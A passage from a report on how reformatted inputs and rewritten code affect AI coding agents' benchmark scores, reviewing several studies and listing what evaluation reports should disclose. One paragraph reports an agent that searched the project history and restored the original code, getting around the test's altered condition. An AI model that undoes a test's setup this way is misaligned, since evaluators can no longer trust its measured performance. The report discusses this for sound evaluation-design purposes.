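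The thesis attributes the stable scores to the agents' ability to read the project, run its tests and correct mistakes. This is plausible, but no group of agents worked without those tools, so the experiment can't confirm it. The score may also have hidden some failures, because it was the share of a task's tests that passed, including tests that had passed before the agent changed anything. Most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, so an agent could score above 90% without solving the problem, a result that pass@1 would count as a failure.

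*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026) reports a very different result for agents on another kind of task, finding security flaws. When the researchers rewrote the code without changing what it did, the average success rate over six combinations of model and agent software fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. The researchers had chosen tasks that this model could solve in their original form, which favours the originals and may exaggerate its drop. They did not select tasks this way for the other models.

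In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found effects between these extremes. They tested four models in two agent harnesses on 54 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, running each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Each combination of model, harness and benchmark gives one comparison, for 16 in total. The success rate fell in 13, by at most 6.7 points, and six of the drops were significant. Chance alone would make about one of the 16 comparisons significant.

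A model's sensitivity in one setting poorly predicted its sensitivity in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop, in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro, but three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the rewritten code cost 4% to 23% more to work on in all eight comparisons. An agent may therefore compensate for an unfamiliar format by spending more, which scores alone would not show.

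One agent in that study looked through the project's history, found that the latest commit had rewritten the code, and restored the old version. An evaluator who gives an agent a converted data file should therefore remove the original file and any record of the conversion.

In all three studies, the agent had to understand or edit the changed code, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how an agent would handle miles or nested records.

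### Lack of ability or nuisance

If the controls show that a model can do the computation and fails only at reading the new input, whether this counts as a lack of ability depends partly on what "ability" should cover.

One view is that a model that fails when the input format changes lacks programming skill. Much of everyday programming consists of converting data from one format to another, and nobody would call a programmer skilled who could average speeds only when they were given in kilometres per hour. If the prompt describes the format completely, the model has the information it needs, so its failure is a programming failure. Mahmud and colleagues make a related point about code, that if superficial changes affect an agent, its benchmark score may overstate its reliability in use.

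The other view is that the format is an accident of how someone wrote the benchmark, so scores on a test of algorithms shouldn't depend on it. Hadhoud and colleagues similarly argue that contest programming is fundamentally about problem solving, and that benchmarks should score the plan and the code separately. A failure that one added sentence can prevent also seems less serious than one that no help can fix.

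Both views are reasonable, and which one to use depends on what the score is for. A company that wants a model to process files from hundreds of suppliers without supervision should use the 66% from the invented example, because nobody will be there to write a converter for each file. Better still, the company should test the model on its own suppliers' formats, since a result for miles may not carry over to nested records.

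A comparison of how well two models devise algorithms should use the scores both models get with the converter. Otherwise, the model with more practice reading odd inputs may score higher for that reason alone.

When a safety test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, the higher score matters more, because that person could supply the conversion factor or the converter. The test should include any help a determined user could easily provide.

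A failure shouldn't count against the model for any of these purposes if the prompt left out a fact the program needed, such as the unit of the answer. The model had to guess, and the right response is to repair the task.

### What a report should disclose

*Test of Time* recommends that researchers document how they built a benchmark and report how much scores fluctuate when the same problem appears in another form. For a study of input formats, a reader needs at least the following:

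- **The change.** One sentence that states it, its class (meaning-preserving, interface or requirement), and the full prompt and tests of at least one task in both versions.
- **The tasks.** Where they came from, when they became public, who or what rewrote them, how many dropped out and why, and how many faults a human check found.
- **The model.** Its exact version and training cutoff, the date of the test, the sampling settings, and for an agent its software, tools and spending limit.
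- **The grading.** The extraction rule, the numerical tolerance, the time and memory limits, and the scores before and after any regrading.
- **The results for each task.** The number of programs per task, the tasks lost and gained, the confidence interval, and the flips between two runs of the original.
- **The failures by type.** Programs that never ran belong in a separate count. In Drăgoi's study, 78 runs scored zero because the code didn't compile, and these runs accounted for most of the variation in the scores.
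- **Every control, including those that changed nothing.** The order of the steps, the exact text of each kind of help, and the score of the original with the same help.
- **The cost.** The tokens or money spent in each format, since an agent can keep its score by working longer.
- **The raw replies and the code.** With these, someone else can regrade the programs. Unpublished tasks are the exception, because releasing them would end their use as a control. The report can describe how the evaluator wrote them and give one example that future tests won't use.
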